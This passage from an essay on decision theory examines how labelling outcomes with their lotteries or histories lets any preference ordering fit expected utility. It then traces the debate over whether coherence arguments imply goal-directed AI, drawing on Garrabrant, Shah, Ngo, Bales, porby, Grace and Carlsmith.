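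The rule also gives the mother's preference for a fair toss. With Diamond's utilities, handing the treat to one child is worth √(1 · 0) = 0 and a fair toss is worth √(½ · ½) = ½. After Abigail wins, the mother doesn't toss again as long as she keeps counting Benjamin's lost chance. Describing the outcomes in more detail could produce the same behaviour, by distinguishing "Atlanta" from "Atlanta after Bob had an 80% chance of California".

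Garrabrant's approach avoids impossible lotteries because it treats Atlanta as the same outcome however it was chosen, but it has other difficulties. The couple must decide which lost chances count. If a job offer that vanished overnight counts, Bob could ask whether a job he nearly applied for ten years ago does too. The rule also depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. Changing Bob's utilities to 0.55, 0.65 and 1 would make no difference to an expected utility maximiser, because the ratios of their differences stay the same. Under Garrabrant's rule, however, the couple would then choose Atlanta even without the chance of California.

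Garrabrant suggests that a single person can use the rule to be fair to their own competing preferences. But they couldn't use it to justify the three-outcome pattern, however many competing preferences they have. The geometric mean of several averages is never less than the average of the geometric means, so a coin flip between A and B is worth at least the average of their values. If A and B are both better than C, the coin flip is also better than C.

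## Putting the whole history into the outcome

Garrabrant keeps the outcomes short and gives up independence. We can instead keep independence and add to every outcome the whole lottery it came from. Forecasts, disappointment and fair draws were particular facts about the lottery that an agent might have some reason to care about. Adding the whole lottery requires no such reason, and it turns any ordering that has a value function V into a case of expected utility.

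### Labelling outcomes with their lotteries

Let (x, p) be the outcome x when it came from the lottery p. An agent that faces p gets the labelled outcome (x, p) with probability p(x). We give all these labelled outcomes the same utility, which is the value of the whole lottery:

U(x, p) = V(p).

The expected utility of p is then

Σ p(x) · U(x, p) = V(p) · Σ p(x) = V(p),

because the probabilities add up to 1. Expected utility therefore ranks the lotteries as V does, and V ranks them as the agent does. The proof needs to know nothing about the agent except that V exists.

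For the agent with the fixed charge of 2, V was 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C when they were certain, and 0.5 for the flip. "A after a flip" and "B after a flip" therefore each have a utility of 0.5. The flip's expected utility is also 0.5, which is less than C's utility of 1. The three-outcome pattern now fits expected utility.

The earlier proof that no utility function fits used the same number u(A) for A on its own and for A in the flip. When each outcome's label includes its whole history, two different lotteries never have an outcome in common. Independence compares mixtures that share a component, so it never compares two different lotteries that the agent could face, and the agent satisfies it only vacuously.

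This doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Thornley (2023) notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent that violates any of the four axioms has no expected-utility representation, but this holds for a fixed list of outcomes. There is still no utility function u that represents the agent's ranking of lotteries over A, B and C, even though one represents a ranking of lotteries over a much longer list.

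### What the utilities stop measuring

The pattern involves five labelled outcomes: A, B and C for certain, and A and B after a flip. The first three must come in the right order. The only condition on the other two is

U(C) > ½·U(A after a flip) + ½·U(B after a flip).

If C has a utility of 1, then 0.9 and −0.1 fit, since their average is 0.4. So do 10 and −10, or −10 and 10. The agent's preferences would be the same whether winning A in a flip is wonderful, slightly worse than getting C, or a disaster.

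The explanations in earlier sections are other ways to fill in the two numbers. In each of them, getting A, B or C for certain is worth 3, 2 or 1 respectively.

| Explanation | A after a flip | B after a flip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full label, with V(flip) for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A prize is worth less if it came from a draw | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The agent cares about its log score (k = 3) | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
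| The agent compares its prize with the other one | 3.5 | −2 | 0.75 |

Choices among A, B, C and the flip can't distinguish between these explanations, because the order of the four options is the same in every row.

The numbers for the certain outcomes also mean little, because only the order of V's values matters. We could replace V with its cube, which gives A, B, C and the flip the values 27, 8, 1 and 0.125, and the proof would work just as well. The step from C to B was originally as large as the step from B to A, but with the cubes the first is 7 and the second is 19. In the ordinary theory the ratio between two such steps never changes, so utility can measure how much more the agent wants one thing than another, but under the full label it can't.

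Putting the whole history into the outcome also removes the theory's ability to predict choices. Carlsmith's *On expected utility* (2022) describes a gardener who would like to go for a walk but has heard that deer may eat the garden. The gardener thinks saving the garden is worth giving up ten walks. If a walk with the garden intact is worth 1 and a walk with the garden ruined is worth 0, staying home to guard the garden is worth 0.9. The gardener should therefore go out if the chance of deer is below 10% and stay in if it is above. Knowing how many walks the garden is worth to the gardener is enough to predict the choice at every other probability.

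If each outcome's label includes the risk that preceded it, "a ruined garden after a 5% risk" and "a ruined garden after a 6% risk" are separate outcomes. A gardener who goes out at a 5% risk can then consistently make any choice at 6%.

The same is true of the agent with the flip. An agent with the fixed charge prefers C to a gamble that gives A with a 999 in 1,000 chance and B otherwise, whereas an agent that cares about its log score prefers that gamble even to B. We can find labelled utilities that fit either preference once we know it, but we can't use them to predict which preference the agent will have.

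The only remaining constraint is that V is a ranking, so an agent that prefers p to q and q to r must prefer p to r. Past choices can therefore predict a new choice between lotteries that the agent has already compared with others, but they predict nothing about a lottery that is new to it.

The specific explanations do better because they restrict how utility can depend on the label. For the agent that cares about its log score, the same number k applies to every lottery. Once we know how much the agent values A, B and C for certain, we can work out k from its attitude to one gamble and then predict its attitude to every other gamble. If any of those predictions is wrong, the explanation is wrong. With the full label, there is a separate number for each lottery, so no preference between two lotteries could count against the explanation.

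We can't measure the labelled utilities directly by asking the agent how it ranks "A after a flip" for certain, because nobody can be sure of getting that outcome. The same is true of "Abigail, after a fair draw". Broome's test would rule out most of the labels anyway, since the agent has no good reason to care about them.

### Orderings without a value function

Some complete and transitive orderings have no V. For example, suppose an agent always prefers the smaller chance of C, and breaks ties by preferring the larger chance of A. For each chance c < 1 of getting C, the agent prefers the lottery that otherwise gives A to the one that otherwise gives B, so V would have to leave a gap between their values. The gaps for different values of c can't overlap, because every lottery with a smaller chance of C ranks higher. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many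 fractions as values of c. But the fractions can be listed one after another and the values of c can't, so this ordering has no V.

Labelling each outcome with its lottery can't give this agent a utility function that fits its preferences. If some utilities for the labelled outcomes did fit them, the expected utility of each lottery would itself be a V. So the labelling works for exactly the orderings that already have a V.

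This agent satisfies independence but violates continuity. We can represent its preferences by giving each outcome a pair of numbers, such as (0, 1) for A, (0, 0) for B and (−1, 0) for C. To compare two lotteries, we average each number separately and look at the second average only if the first is tied. An agent that can't compare two lotteries violates completeness, and it has no V either, because any two numbers can be compared. Bales notes that formal models exist for agents that violate continuity, and even for agents that violate completeness as well, but he adds that models with so few constraints may turn out to be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

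### Preferences that go round in a circle

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no function V can represent its preferences, since V(A) would have to be greater than itself. To remove the cycle by relabelling the outcomes, the label has to include more than the lottery the outcome came from, because A for certain is the same lottery whether the alternative was B or C. Maurice included the alternative in the outcome when he distinguished two ways of staying at home.

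We can do this for every choice at once by adding the full set of options to the label. We give a utility of 1 to every result of the option the agent picks from that set, and 0 to every result of the other options. The agent's choice then has an expected utility of 1, and every alternative has 0. This works for anyone who makes a definite choice from each set, including someone who always takes the alphabetically first option. It also removes the last prediction, because choosing p over q and q over r no longer implies anything about the choice between p and r.

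Including the time of a choice in the outcome can have the same effect. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent has lost three pennies and its preferences seem circular, but it may prefer a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. These preferences involve six different outcomes and don't form a circle.

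An agent might even adopt such a utility function to make itself consistent. porby suggests this in *One path to coherence*, by analogy with an ideal predictor, whose utility function covers only its outputs given its inputs. The agent stops caring about A, B and C as states of the world and cares only about responding to each offer as its old preferences would have made it. It then has a utility function without any change in its behaviour.

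The agent could instead drop one of the three preferences, but it has no basis for choosing which. Whichever it drops, the change will lead to choices it now considers worse. Bales considers an AI system that has these circular preferences and trains a successor that doesn't. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so it sees the successor as paying to make things worse.

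porby doesn't expect every agent to take the path of conditional preferences. Humans have many preferences about the world that depend on one another, so if they made one circle conditional they might have to do the same to much else that they would rather keep. A model that developers have trained only to predict already has mostly conditional preferences, and for such a model porby thinks this is the simplest way to become consistent.

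However, the agent still loses a penny on every trade, even though trading has higher utility under its new utility function. porby therefore expects agents that resolve their circular preferences in ways that save resources to survive better, or at least to control more of the world.

The strength of this pressure depends on whether anyone exploits the circle. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no director has any. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards go on voting despite fierce competition between companies, so presumably the circles seldom do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. To profit from a circle, a trader has to know about it and have X, Y and Z to offer.

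### Any behaviour maximises something

The same construction has been central to a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a process strong enough to produce a very capable system would also remove any plainly wasteful behaviour, so the system would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people worry that such a maximiser would harm us in pursuing its goal.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every possible system maximises some utility function if the outcomes are complete histories of the world. The function assigns 1 to histories in which the system always acts exactly as it in fact would, and 0 to all others. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this and extends it to every object in the universe, since each one maximises the function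 that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

So if all we know about a system is that it maximises some utility function, we can't infer that it wants money, power or its own survival, or even that it wants anything at all. The theorems leave open whether future systems will have dangerous goals, so people who expect them to must give some further reason.

Requiring utilities to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment might rule out the robot's utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines this proposal with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only states matter, the traveller has spent $150 to get back to where they started, but a utility function over histories could reflect a liking for round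 trips.

Ngo replies that no theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and that many sensible goals are about histories. An author may hope that at least one person will read their book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether this happened, since records can disappear or be false. In another example, which Ngo credits to Shah, someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they played the rest.

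Restricting outcomes to states doesn't show that the traveller is irrational either. They come home older and perhaps sunburnt, with memories of the trip, so they never return to exactly the same state. To call the trip pointless, we have to decide that these differences don't matter, and the axioms don't help us decide that. Ngo later added a note expressing doubt about the essay's precise definitions, but still stands by its broad argument.

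### Limits on the utility function

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, distinguishes between systems that we can model as maximising expected utility and systems that are worth modelling that way. It claims that if a system is worth modelling this way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, we would have to know all its twitches already, so the function saves us no work. But "it wants to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps us predict moves in positions nobody has seen before.

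Bales likewise concludes that we can learn something about AI systems from expected utility only if we limit the utility functions and probabilities they might have. He suggests that capable systems may have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. This is plausible, but simplicity alone doesn't lead to the goals that people worry about. A robot that follows the very simple rule "always turn left", for example, has no use for money. Bales also observes that the argument then depends on substantial knowledge of what AI systems will be like, which the appeal to the axioms was supposed to make unnecessary. Knowing what goals a system is likely to have may be more useful than the expected utility model itself.

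Others limit what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that acts in a series of steps, where only the final state has any value. In this setting, some behaviour is inconsistent with strict preferences. Suppose the agent can reach either of two final states, X and Y, from either of two rooms, and it picks X from the first room and Y from the second. If it cares only about the final state, it must be indifferent between X and Y, whereas if it cares about histories, it may prefer X after the first room and Y after the second.

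This helps only if we have reason to think that the agent cares about final states, and training may provide some. Developers now often train AI systems by rewarding them for the final result of a long task. A system that spent its budget going round in circles would get worse results, so training would weaken the habit. That is a good reason to doubt that capable systems will have wasteful preferences about histories. But it comes from how developers train the systems, not from the axioms, and it doesn't apply to preferences that don't lower the system's reward during training.

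Katja Grace takes a similar middle position in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but says the arguments for consistency still describe a pressure on agents, even if they don't prove where the agents will end up. The lost pennies that porby discusses are one source of such pressure, and the company boards show that agents can withstand it for a long time.

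Carlsmith thinks the objection conflates the question of what a system's preferences are, if it has any, with the question of whether a utility function can represent a given set of preferences over given alternatives. The answer to the second question is often no. For example, no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud and mud to puppies. Representation seems trivial only because the first question is hard, so people are tempted to attribute to a system whatever preferences would fit its behaviour.

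To show that the first question can have an answer, Carlsmith imagines taking a twitching man outside the world and offering him two buttons. One creates a world in which he twitches exactly as he does now, and the other creates a world in which he is healthy. If he maximised a utility function that ranks his present twitches above everything else, he would reliably press the first button. Instead he would twitch until he hit one of them by accident. Likewise, someone who has lost money by trading fruit in a circle can claim to enjoy swapping fruit. If they don't, the claim may save them from being called irrational, but they have still lost the money.

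We can test the agent that prefers C to the flip in a similar way. Under the full label, A after a flip is worth 0.5 to it and C is worth 1. Once the coin has landed heads, we offer to exchange its A for C. If it values A after a flip at only 0.5, it should accept. The agent with the fixed charge would refuse, because the uncertainty is over and it prefers A to C. We could still keep the value of 0.5 by treating "C in exchange for A after a flip" as yet another outcome, worth less than 0.5. The axioms allow this, but the only evidence for the new number would be the refusal it is meant to explain.
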